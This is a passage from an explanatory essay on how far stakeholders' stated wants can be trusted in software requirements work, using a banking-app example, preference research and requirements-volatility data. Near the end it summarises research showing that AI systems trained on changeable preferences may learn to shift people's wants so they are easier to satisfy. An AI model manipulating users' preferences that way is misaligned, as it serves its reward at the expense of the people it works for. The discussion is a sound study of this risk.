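The stakes in these experiments were also low. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and adults were more likely to catch changes to opinions they held strongly. A customer's account of something that annoys her every morning is probably more reliable than her account of a menu's colour.

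### Preferences that form in the asking

A speaker could also fail to know what she wants because she has not yet formed a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were nearly equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

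In one experiment, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, although people should ask more for the bet they prefer. The students rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they did not, so indifference does not explain the reversals. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money after careful instruction and still reversed more than half of their choices of the safe bet.

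Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people approach pricing and choosing differently. When setting a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually too little. When choosing, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, they listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals survived all their controls. Later economists eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

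Slovic also describes a case closer to a requirements interview, in which researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes. One saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose it. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Two analysts could therefore record stakeholders' answers accurately and still write opposite requirements, if one asks them to choose between a safer system and a cheaper one and the other asks what the extra safety is worth.

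Slovic compares views about preferences to three baseball umpires in an old joke. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence mostly favours the last view, that people form preferences when asked about them. If this is true of a particular question, there was no want before the interview for an analyst to check the answer against, whereas in Jureta's problem the want exists but is hidden. The analyst can still check whether different ways of asking give the same answer. When they don't, Slovic advises helping the person build a value they can defend instead of trying to uncover one.

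Slovic's claim that people construct their preferences covers only options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People don't need to construct a preference against paying the same bill twice, for example. Simon et al. (2008) found that when people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, the shift disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They take this as evidence of construction, since the new preferences served only the decision at hand. But a return to earlier preferences implies a baseline, which an analyst may be able to find by waiting a little.

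### Reports from interested parties

Some stakeholders know exactly what they want and have reasons not to say so. Jureta says their statements may be "cheap talk", meaning that what they say has no bearing on what they do. Economists use the term for messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. Such messages can still carry information, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much.

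In their model, a sender knows a number and a receiver has to act on it, but the sender would like a somewhat different action from the one that suits the receiver. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

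In an invented example, a branch manager in a requirements interview knows how badly the branch needs a new reporting feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The analyst wants to spend effort equal to the need. The manager, whose branch does not pay for the work, wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the effort spent and the effort that side wants.

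If the analyst believed the manager's figures, the manager would add 0.1 to every one. An analyst who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the manager would add more. Exact figures cannot survive, but two rough grades can. Suppose the manager says "it can wait" when the need is below some cut-off x and "it's urgent" when it is above. The analyst responds with the average need in each range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. A manager exactly at the cut-off has to be indifferent between these responses, so the manager's ideal, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

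x + 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 0.3

The manager therefore says "it's urgent" for any need from 0.3 upward, and the analyst responds with 0.65. With this much bias, no arrangement with three or more grades is stable. Even if the analyst handed out a form with a scale from 1 to 100, the answer would show only which side of 0.3 the need is on. If the manager's bias were 0.25 or more, even two grades would be unstable, and the analyst would learn nothing from the manager's words. Gordon notes that when the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does, there is a finite limit on how many different actions the receiver will take.

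The analyst can do better by asking for something the manager can prove. Suppose each branch has a log of the hours its staff lose because they lack the feature, and managers can hide the log but not fake it. The manager of the worst-hit branch will show it. The analyst then knows that the other branches are less badly hit, so the manager of the worst-hit branch among those has a reason to show its log too. This repeats until almost every manager has disclosed. The logs record lost hours rather than desires, but inferring one from the other requires only a mild assumption about people.

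### How far graded evidence goes

An engineer can accept nearly all of this and carry on working. The bank in the previous section needed to be about 83% sure that customers wanted the second check removed, and it can become that sure by gathering evidence. Suppose an interview study, a trial and the complaints file each provide independent evidence that is three times as likely if customers want the change as if they don't. Starting from even odds, the bank would then have odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%, that customers want the change, so it should go ahead.

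*What Lies Behind Requirements?* (Burnay, Bouraga and colleagues, 2020) describes something like this as normal practice, in which an engineer typically records a requirement once several statements support it. The paper also proposes grading each statement by whether the stakeholder has used the feature in the same kind of system, has used it somewhere else, or only supposes it would help. The same sentence can get different grades depending on who says it, so the analyst has to ask where it came from.

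This answers Jureta's worry for most features of most systems, but it works less well when the pieces of evidence are not independent. If the interviews, the trial and the complaints all come from the same few enthusiastic customers, the bank has closer to one piece of evidence than three. The odds are then about 3 to 1, a probability of about 75%, and the bank should not build yet.

Corroboration also fails when every piece of evidence relies on the same mistaken assumption about how people act. Suppose the bank turns the second check off by default and 95% of customers leave it off. Few complain, and most are still using the app a year later. Customers might behave this way because they want the check gone or because they rarely change settings, and more data of the same kind won't show which. The bank could instead turn the check on by default for a random half of its customers. If 95%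 of that half leave it on, the first figure measured how rarely customers change the default, not whether they wanted the check.

Higher stakes require more evidence. If a correct guess about what stakeholders want gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 999, the engineer needs to be 99.9% sure. Starting from even odds, that takes seven independent pieces of evidence as strong as the bank's, since six give odds of only 729 to 1. A bank with a million customers might collect that many. An engineer who needs to know what one regulator would accept in an emergency usually can't, because most of the available evidence comes from the same regulator's statements.

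## Wants about systems nobody has used yet

A customer can know exactly what she wants today and say so honestly, but still be wrong about the system she is asking for, because her request is a forecast of what she will want when she uses it. Jureta calls this problem uncertainty. Often the customer is also predicting an experience she has never had (speculation).

Jureta had not ridden in a driverless car in 2017, so a designer who asked what Jureta expected from one was asking about desires that did not exist yet. People answering such a question tend to picture the ride in isolation and forget other things that affect it. For example, they might not consider that the car could fly, which would matter to a passenger afraid of flying. Jureta also doubts that anyone in 1995 could have known whether they would want a 2017 iPhone, or whether they would prefer one button or two on the front.

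The car example originally involved both problems, but they can now occur separately. Someone who takes a driverless taxi to work today doesn't have to speculate about what the ride is like, though she still has to forecast whether she will want one next winter. In 1995 almost nobody had used anything like a smartphone, so most people could only speculate about which buttons they wanted on one. Asking people closer to the launch date reduces uncertainty, but they will speculate less only if they have used something like the system, such as a prototype.

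### Projecting today's feelings

People also mispredict their wants about things they know well. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Their model is:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

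Utility measures how much a person gets out of something, and a state is anything that shifts her tastes, such as hunger, mood or habit. The number *a* ranges from 0, where she predicts her future tastes perfectly, to 1, where she assumes she will always feel as she does now.

Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether people were hungry or full when they chose. The table gives the percentage who picked an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

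| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Suppose people whose hunger was the same at both times chose what they would really want. Then 26% want an unhealthy snack after lunch, but 42% of hungry people ordered one for that time. They adjusted in the right direction from 78%, but not far enough. If we treat the percentages as utilities, which is only a rough guide, a is about 0.3 for the hungry people and 0.4 for the full ones. All of them had been hungry and full thousands of times, so familiarity does not remove the bias.

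The same error appears with slower changes. Researchers asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life in a year's time, with and without the operation, then followed up a year later. Those who had received a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who had not had a higher one. Both groups had underestimated how much they would get used to their situation. The one possible exception Loewenstein and colleagues know of is noise, which people expect to get used to but tend to find more irritating over time. If control-room staff say they could live with a new alarm, its designer should probably not rely on that answer.

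### A request made on a bad day

Loewenstein and colleagues apply their model to someone buying a durable good, such as a tent, whose value to her varies from day to day. She cannot use the good on the day she buys it, so the model closely fits a customer requesting a feature the bank hasn't built yet.

Suppose the bank's customer makes 100 payments a year (all the numbers here are invented). Removing the second check is worth 1 unit to her per payment, averaged over good days and bad. On one payment in 50, the text message with her code arrives late, and skipping the check would be worth 9 units. Over the year, weaker security costs her 200 units. The change would therefore leave her worse off:

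100 × 1 − 200 = −100

She fills in the bank's feedback form just after a code has arrived late. With a at 0.3, she predicts that each future payment without the check will be worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4

and that the year as a whole will be worth 100 × 3.4 − 200 = 140. She asks for the change, and she is sincere. Any a above 1/8 would have been enough to make her ask.

The number of requests also depends on how the bank collects them. If an analyst interviewed many customers like her, each after a random payment, about 2% would ask for the change. But a feedback form is available after every payment, and the chance that at least one of 100 codes arrives late is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Most of these customers would therefore ask for the change at some point during the year, although none of them would benefit from it.

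Loewenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Someone with a single chance to buy may err in either direction, but someone with many chances will tend to buy too much, because she can buy later if she declines now but usually can't undo a purchase. The same applies to features, which companies find easier to add than to remove. A bank could spot some of the bad-day requests by recording what had happened to each customer just before she wrote in.

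The model's designers say that a single value of a is too restrictive for general use, because people may predict some changes in their tastes better than others. Some people also know about the bias and avoid shopping when hungry. Meyer and Zhao's *The Psychology of Intuitive Forecasts of New Product Utility* (2007) reviews projection bias and three other errors in valuing new products, and concludes that consumers will tend to overbuy technology, at least under some conditions.

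### From saying to doing

Researchers have more data on whether people do what they said they would than on whether they like the result. Follow-through is an imperfect measure of how well people forecast their wants, because someone who doesn't carry out a plan might still want what she planned for. Morwitz (2012) points out in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* that someone who planned to buy a car may lose her job, or the manufacturer may delay the model she was waiting for.

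A review by Paschal Sheeran, cited in McDermott (2016), found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and action across many kinds of behaviour. Intentions therefore account for about 28% of the variation in what people do (0.53 squared). But a correlation cannot show that the intention caused the action. For example, someone who already runs every morning will intend to run tomorrow and will do it, mostly out of habit.

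Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but changed behaviour by only 0.36. Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that intentions do influence behaviour, though less than correlational studies had suggested. If a polished demonstration makes a bank's customers more enthusiastic about a system, the bank should expect their use of it to increase by less than their enthusiasm did.

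Stated intentions can still improve sales forecasts for existing products and services. In *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) tested four methods of forecasting from intentions on French car sales, two sets of American car sales and American wireless phone subscriptions. All four methods were more accurate than a simple projection of past sales, and combining them cut the error by about a third. In the French data, the error fell from about 3.3% of the number of buyers to 2.3%.

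All of these methods adjusted people's stated intentions, using the proportion of people who had given the same answer last time and gone on to buy. An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars had found that past sales predicted car and house sales better than intentions did. Armstrong and colleagues reanalysed both sets of data and could not reconcile the results, though they suspect that the earlier survey's sampling or its crude yes, no or maybe question caused the conflict.

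They also mention that in many surveys, most purchases come from people who had said they had no plans to buy. Suppose 10 households in 100 plan to buy a car and half of them do, while 10% of the other 90 buy one unexpectedly. That makes 5 planned purchases and 9 unplanned ones. By the same arithmetic, most users of a feature that few customers asked for could be people who never mentioned it.

### How newness affects the forecast

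The methods that worked for cars and phone subscriptions need a record of past sales, so Armstrong and colleagues draw no conclusions about new products. Separate market research, including *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997), has examined what makes intentions data accurate. According to *New product forecasting*, a section of a forecasting textbook, intentions match behaviour more closely for variations on familiar products than for completely new ones, and predict it best when researchers measure them just beforehand.

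In *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008), members of an online panel rated the newness of 28 communication and entertainment products they planned to buy. A product scored as newer if buyers were unsure of its benefits and what they would have to trade for them, expected to change their behaviour, and thought the product would let them do things they couldn't easily do before. Newness in this sense is different from age. Flat-screen televisions and streaming television came out in the same year, but buyers rated streaming as much newer.

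About four months later, Alexander asked 620 of these people about 1,738 purchases they had said they would make within six months. An estimated 28% to 37% had followed through on the least new product, a flat-screen television, and 13% to 19% on the newest, a blogging service. Newness made no detectable difference one month after people stated their intentions, but the gap widened as the months passed. People who had not yet bought the most familiar products became more likely to do so, while those still waiting to buy the newest ones became less likely.

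The evidence for the overall gap is weaker than the evidence that it widened over time. When Alexander reanalysed the data by product instead of by individual answer, newness alone no longer had a statistically significant effect on follow-through, though it did once the analysis controlled for price and how many people already owned each product. The widening was significant either way. Only 38% of the people Alexander invited to the follow-up took part, and they reported their own purchases.

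In a related study that Alexander describes, people who were within a week of getting a new piece of technology predicted how much they would use it at first. Their predictions were less accurate for the newest products. They had already decided to buy and had almost no time to change their minds, so their predictions were already wrong when they made them.

Relying on people's enthusiasm for something new can be very expensive. In the late 1980s, GO Corporation promoted a computer that people would operate with a pen. The company attracted eager potential customers and $75 million from investors, but when it had a product six years later, hardly anyone bought it.

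### Experiences that change the person

The projection-bias formula gives a weight of 1 − a to the utility a person will have in the future state, which assumes she has some idea what that utility will be. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that sometimes she cannot have any idea.

Paul starts from an ordinary picture of rational choice, in which a person imagines what each option would be like for her, gives it a value, and weights that value by how likely the outcome is. Some experiences can't be imagined this way, because nobody can know what they are like without having them. For example, a person who has never tasted durian cannot work out its taste from a description. Other experiences change what a person cares about most. Having a first child often does both, and Paul calls such experiences transformative. Beforehand, the would-be parent cannot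 assess what her later life will be like for her, or assume that she will judge it by her present values.

Paul also discusses cochlear implants, which give some deaf people a form of hearing. Suppose an analyst asks a woman who has been deaf since birth what she wants from one. She doesn't know what hearing is like, and hearing may change how much she values sound, or her place in a community that uses sign language. Her answer could be honest and still tell the analyst little about what she will want afterwards. But Paul's argument applies only to choices that depend on what the experience is like, so the woman can still reasonably want an implant that lets her notice a fire alarm.

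Elizabeth Harman and other philosophers object that the woman can ask people who already have implants. Their reports can give her good reason to expect that she will be glad of one, even if she cannot imagine hearing. Paul replies that these reports describe how other people fared, and the woman may not know whether she resembles them in the ways that matter. Paul adds that somebody who makes a major life decision purely from statistics, ignoring her own perspective, has stopped deciding for herself. Paul suggests deciding instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like.

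The worry about deciding for oneself hardly applies to an engineer, who designs for thousands of people and has good reason to use statistics about them. Paul's first point is harder to dismiss. The first system of its kind has no earlier users to ask, so the objection fails in the cases where the bank most needs it. When earlier users exist, they judge the system by the values they have now.

In a study cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, researchers asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer. 10% of healthy people said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. If projection bias explains the difference, the healthy people were wrong about what they would want. If illness changes what people value, both groups may have answered correctly for themselves, and somebody would still have to decide whose answer should govern the treatment,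 which more accurate forecasting would not settle.

### When to rely on a forecast

Few requests to a bank are like this. Armstrong and colleagues list conditions under which stated intentions predict well: the decision is important to the person, she has a plan and can carry it out, new information is unlikely to change it, she makes the decision herself, and she is willing to report her plan correctly. A customer who pays the same landlord every month meets nearly all of these conditions when the bank asks whether she would save his details if the app let her from next week. The task is familiar, the wait is short, and the change is small enough to picture by thinking about last month's payment.

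The same customer is much less reliable at predicting whether, in three years, she will want software that moves her savings between accounts without asking her. She has never given up that kind of control, and doing so may change how closely she wants to follow her money.

For requests that fall between these two, the bank can keep a record, as the car forecasters did. If 40% of the customers who asked for similar features in the past went on to use them, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next request, however strongly the customer words it.

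## How stated intentions go out of date

A stated intention goes out of date when it was right at the time the person stated it but no longer is. This differs from a customer misjudging what she will want next year, since her statement is wrong from the start.

Suppose the bank's customer says in March that she must be able to pay without a second check. She means it, and the bank signs off a specification that includes her request. In September, thieves begin snatching unlocked phones and emptying any accounts that are logged in. One of her neighbours loses his savings, and now she wants the check back. The app is due the following September, 18 months after sign-off, and the specification still contains her request from March.

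### Why a want lapses

The customer cares about quick payments and safe money as much as she did before the fraud, but her circumstances have changed, so the same concerns now lead her to ask for something different.

A stated intention can also go out of date because the person learned something, even if nothing around her changed. This happened when the customer tried a prototype and realised that she wanted unchecked payments only to people on her contact list. Her values may also change. After having a child, she might care more about never losing money than about saving ten seconds. The system can also change what she wants. After a year of paying with one tap, she may resent a fingerprint scan that never used to bother her, and that she would not resent if the bank had kept requiring it.

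An analyst has to look for each cause in a different place. Fraud statistics can help the analyst notice changed surroundings early, and a prototype lets stakeholders learn much of what they would otherwise learn only after the system is built. When values change, the analyst can do little except ask again. A want that the system produces doesn't exist until people have used the system for a while.

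Learning is a borderline case. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) separates changes in what people need from changes in what they think they need, and both from changes to the document. By that distinction, the prototype changed only what the customer thought she needed, because she had needed the contact-list condition all along. Her sentence was an accurate statement of her intention that went out of date, though judged by her needs it had been wrong from the start.

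Fritzsche and Broy (2008), in *Criteria for the Evaluation of Requirements Engineering Methods*, sort the causes of changing requirements by whether a project can influence them. They count misunderstandings, missing stakeholders and wrong cost estimates as causes it can influence, and new laws, new technologies and changes in business strategy or processes as causes it can't. They note, however, that introducing the system can itself change business processes. Many causes of both kinds have nothing to do with what anyone wants. If the bank cuts the budget and drops a feature, the requirement has changed, but customers may want the feature as much as ever.

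### The two lags

Burnay and Jureta model how requirements age. Their model includes a learning function that turns a person's experience and intentional states into requirements. In the model, the environment keeps changing, and people know only some of the facts about it. They could find out more with enough time and money, and they forget some of what they once knew. In one example, a stakeholder remembers that a similar project failed two months ago but forgets a discussion from last year that settled the project's main goal. People improve their requirements by checking whether earlier requests would solve their problem.

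An engineer then needs time to collect what people have learned. Burnay and Jureta call this delay the lag of elicitation, and adding more engineers shortens it but cannot remove it. The engineer also has to use today's requirements to specify a system for some future date. The time between the two is the lag of specification. If R(now) stands for the requirements people have today and R(launch) for those they will have when the system arrives, the specification is sound only if

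R(now) = R(launch)

Engineers usually assume this by default, in the absence of any sign that something will change. The longer the lag, the riskier the assumption.

Careful elicitation produces a more accurate record, but it takes longer, so more of the record is out of date by launch. Traditional "waterfall" projects, which finish the requirements before building anything, accept this lag in return for a careful record. Agile projects build in short cycles and ask stakeholders again each time, which keeps requirements current but causes a lot of rework and makes constant demands on stakeholders. Burnay and Jureta don't know where the best balance lies between recording requirements accurately and keeping them current.

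An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose 2% of the requirements that are still valid lapse each month. The share that survives 18 months is

0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.70

If the bank had 100 correct requirements in March, about 30 would be wrong when the app came out.

The same invented rate can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that after *m* months of interviews, the analysts have understood a share 1 − 0.5ᵐ of the requirements correctly, so that each extra month halves the errors. Requirements start to age when the interviews begin, and building takes *b* months. The share that is right at launch is then

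(1 − 0.5ᵐ) × 0.98ᵐ⁺ᵇ

| Months of interviews | Right at launch, 12-month build | Right at launch, 3-month build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 46% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% |
| 5 | 69% | 82% |
| 12 | 62% | 74% |

Five months of interviews is best in both columns, and a year is worse than three months. But after three months of interviews, the bank gains much more from building faster than from further adjusting the length of the interviews. This favours releasing the app in small pieces, as long as the rework doesn't cost more than the extra accuracy is worth.

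Requirements lapse at an uneven rate. After months in which nothing lapsed, a wave of fraud could within a week invalidate every requirement that traded safety for speed. Half a year without changes therefore doesn't show that a bank's list of requirements is stable.

### Freezing the document

Many projects deal with change by freezing the specification. Stakeholders formally approve it, and after that anyone who wants to alter it needs permission. As Jureta points out, this doesn't freeze the stakeholders' intentional states. The freeze controls what the developers build and perhaps what the supplier can charge for, but it has no effect on the thieves or on what the customer wants once she has heard about them. Her approval is good evidence of what she agreed to in March, and it becomes weaker evidence of what she wants with every month that passes. (Jureta's own remedy is to watch for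 signs of expiry and test the requirement again.)

Managers have good reasons to freeze requirements. Fritzsche and Broy cite software engineer Barry Boehm's estimate that a change can cost 200 times as much late in a project as at the beginning. Davis and colleagues accept that changes are expensive, but argue that researchers have counted only half the cost. Development would be cheapest with no requirements at all, but what matters is the cost of satisfying people's needs, which also depends on how far the requirements are from those needs. A project that refuses every change can finish on time, within budget and with few defects, and still deliver an app that customers are afraid to use.

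Davis and colleagues conclude that requirements should change in proportion to needs. They support this with reasoning and sketched curves that have no scale, so the conclusion is hard to apply. A manager can count changes to the requirements document but not changes in what people need, so they can't tell whether a 2% change per month is too much or too little.

Their argument also shows why some resistance to change is useful. They call a change to the document "capricious" if no change in need justifies it, as when the bank acts on a request a customer made on a bad day. If the bank waits a month and asks again, she may have lost interest. But the same delay would be harmful after the wave of fraud, so the bank needs a rule that depends on why people are asking.

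### Measured rates of change

In 1979 Boehm reported that the requirements for the average project at IBM's Santa Teresa software organisation changed by 25% during development, a figure Burnay and Jureta quote. IBM had set those requirements itself, so outside customers did not cause the changes.

Later estimates vary widely. Davis and colleagues cite figures of 20% to 53% for the share of original requirements that change by the end of a project. PPI's *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (2021) gives measured rates from less than 1% to more than 4% a month. PPI is describing requirements creep, in which a project keeps acquiring new requirements, and a new requirement doesn't mean that an old one has lapsed. If each change were a lapse, between 48% and 83% of requirements would survive the bank's 18 months.

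Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, studied why requirements changed during one 16-month release of a large software product. They measured volatility as the number of added, deleted and modified requirements as a share of the total. It was 6% overall, but reached almost 17% in May 2002, while the team was reviewing the specification, and fell to zero by November.

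Of the 42 requests that affected requirements, 37 involved a single type of change (21 additions, 8 deletions and 8 modifications). Only three of the 37 removed a function because it had become obsolete, the clearest case of an intention going out of date. Twelve improved the design, mostly after developers had come to understand the product better, and three just clarified the wording. Counting every functional enhancement and every change of product strategy as a change in what people wanted gives 13 of the 37 requests, or about a third, though Nurmuliani and colleagues name changing customer needs as a main cause of requirements volatility.

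According to *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), which draws on interviews at 12 companies, most changes to requirements came from stakeholders changing their minds while analysts were still collecting them. One participant instead blamed shifts in markets and technology during a three-year specification process. "Changed their minds" could mean that stakeholders learned something, came to value different things or reacted to events, so these interviews can't separate the causes.

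More recent data come from issue trackers, the databases in which software teams log requirements, tasks and faults. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) reports that the median change to a requirement came 27 days after the requirement was created, compared with 11 days for development work and 8 for maintenance. A quarter of the changes to requirements came at least 260 days after creation. Some of these changes only reorganised the record, for example by linking one item to another.

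All of these figures measure changes to documents, so they may misstate how often wants lapse. They could be too high because they include additions, corrections and rewording, or too low because they leave out people who changed their minds and told nobody, or who asked too late for anyone to act. When volatility falls to zero near the end of a project, the stakeholders may have settled on what they want, or they may have stopped asking for changes. NASA's *Software Requirements Volatility* treats 40% volatility as acceptable at the critical design review, but only 10% by the time the software is ready for testing. Tighter limits make sense because late changes are more disruptive, but a test date gives customers no reason to stop changing their minds. The 2% in the bank's calculation is therefore a plausible rate for changes to a document, but nobody seems to have measured how often wants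 lapse.

### Changed answers without changed minds

To measure wants more directly, researchers can ask people the same question repeatedly. A different answer may then mean that the person's want has changed, or only that she wasn't paying attention. Suppose someone's preference never changes, but she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Her answers in two sittings differ whenever exactly one of them is a mistake:

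2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

She will seem to have changed her mind 9.5% of the time, although she never has.

In a large study of this kind, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Each session had 60 choices. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

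Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five, over an average of about eight days. For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient a person chose most often, then counted how often that person chose the other one. On average, people chose the other patient between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured the same patient.

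The 9.5% above is not directly comparable with this range, because it is the rate at which answers differ between two sittings, while Keswani and colleagues compare each answer with the person's usual one. On their measure, a 5% error rate would produce an instability of about 5%. If all the instability they found were random error, answers from two sittings would differ between 11% and 32% of the time.

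Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because people were less consistent when they found a choice difficult, took more facts into account or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, since people with fixed preferences would also make more errors when a choice is close. The researchers' own measure of difficulty comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which

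ln(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = score of A − score of B

The scores represent how strongly a person favours each patient. If two patients' scores differ by 2.75, she picks the one she favours less 6% of the time, and if they differ by 1.39, 20% of the time. These rates cover the range that Keswani and colleagues observed, even though her preferences never change in the model.

The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often a person's models from two sessions made the same predictions. The longer the gap between the sessions, the less the models agreed. This is better evidence of real change, because random error at a constant rate would make the models disagree but wouldn't make the disagreement grow. However, the correlation between gap and agreement was small, at −0.12, and people may also have become more careless as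 the study went on.

The researchers then tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. They compared the 153 people who were less stable in both their answers and their fitted models with the 147 who were more stable in both. When a separate neural network was trained on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but it predicted every group less well than the individual networks did. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random slip. But for the unstable group, predictions also tended to get worse as people moved further from the answers used in training. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

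An earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used a similar design to study kidney allocation and also found that people's answers fluctuated. According to Keswani and colleagues, the earlier study had fewer than 50 people in each group and did less to examine the consequences for AI. Both studies found that people were more consistent on cases where they agreed with one another. Both also asked about hypothetical patients, and the larger one lasted days, so neither shows how much someone's views might change over the 18 months it takes to build a banking app.

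An analyst can separate noise from change by asking a question twice on the same day and again months later. Suppose customers' answers about the second check disagree 9.5% of the time within a day and 15% of the time across six months. If a share *c* of customers really changed their minds and everyone makes mistakes 5% of the time, the disagreement across six months is

0.095 × (1 − c) + 0.905 × c = 0.15

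which gives a c of about 7%. Most of the inconsistency in this example is noise, and a bank that rewrote its requirements after every changed answer would mostly be chasing mistakes. The analyst would have to disguise the repeated question, as Keswani and colleagues did, or people would simply remember what they had said that morning.

### Whose wants count

When what someone wants really has changed, somebody has to decide whether the system should serve the earlier want or the later one. Keswani and colleagues argue that, for AI systems that learn from people's choices, the answer depends on why the choices changed. Some of their participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier ones better. Researchers can't tell which from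 the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

One helpful test is whether the customer's earlier self would have accepted the change if she had known what her later self knows. If someone had told her in March that thieves would be emptying accounts by autumn, she would probably have asked for the check herself. The same is true of the contact-list condition. In both cases the bank should follow the later want, and the earlier self has no grounds for complaint.

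The test is less useful when her values have changed, because there may be no fact that would persuade the earlier self. There is still a practical reason to favour the later self, who has to live with the system. But people sometimes make a request in order to bind their later selves. If a customer asks the bank to block gambling payments and, for a week, to ignore any request to lift the block, lifting it at her request that night would defeat its purpose.

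The hardest case is when the system itself has changed what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Standard methods assume a single, fixed reward function, but in this model the reward function can change over time, and the system's actions can affect it. If θ is the person's current wants and a is the system's action, each step earns a reward of R(θ, a), and the next θ depends on both the current θ and a.

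A system can maximise the total of these rewards by giving people what they want, or by making them want things that are easier to provide. If changing people's wants leads to higher rewards later, training will favour actions that change them, even if nobody designed the system to manipulate people.

The bank faces a simple version of this problem. Suppose it ignores the fraud and launches the app without the second check. The customer is anxious at first, but within a year she has got used to one-tap payments and stopped thinking about thieves. These invented scores show how good each design is for her, according to her wants at two different times:

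| Design | Judged by her wants at launch | Judged by her wants a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the check | 6 | 6 |
| Drop the check | 2 | 9 |

In a satisfaction survey a year after launch, dropping the check would score 9 and keeping it 6, but judged by what she wanted at launch, keeping it scores 6 and dropping it 2. If the bank relied only on the survey, it would count her loss of caution as a success.

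The bank could avoid this by always judging the app by what people wanted at the start, but then it could never respond to anything they learned later. If it had applied this rule from March, it would have had to ignore the fraud. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means for an AI system to serve someone whose wants can change. They find that each one either risks influence the person would not want or makes the system too cautious, and conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

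Other technical work tends to assume one explanation for the change. Keswani and colleagues describe several examples. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to people's latest choices, which makes sense if they have good reasons for changing their minds. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) is designed to cope with noisy answers, which makes sense if the changes are mistakes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan and colleagues, 2019) models a person who is still learning what she likes. Each method could do harm if its assumption were wrong. For example, if the system had already influenced people's recent choices, giving those choices more weight would strengthen that influence.

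The bank can at least find out whether its app is changing what people want. It could keep the second check for a random half of its customers and ask both halves a year later how much they would mind losing money to a thief. If the customers without the check had become less worried, the app would be the likely cause. The bank would still have to decide whether they had learned that the risk was small or had merely stopped thinking about it, and comparing fraud figures for the two groups would help.

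## Conditions that people leave unsaid

A statement is incomplete when it leaves out a condition that the speaker would insist on if it came up. A customer's request can fail for this reason even if she is honest, knows what she wants and still wants it at launch.

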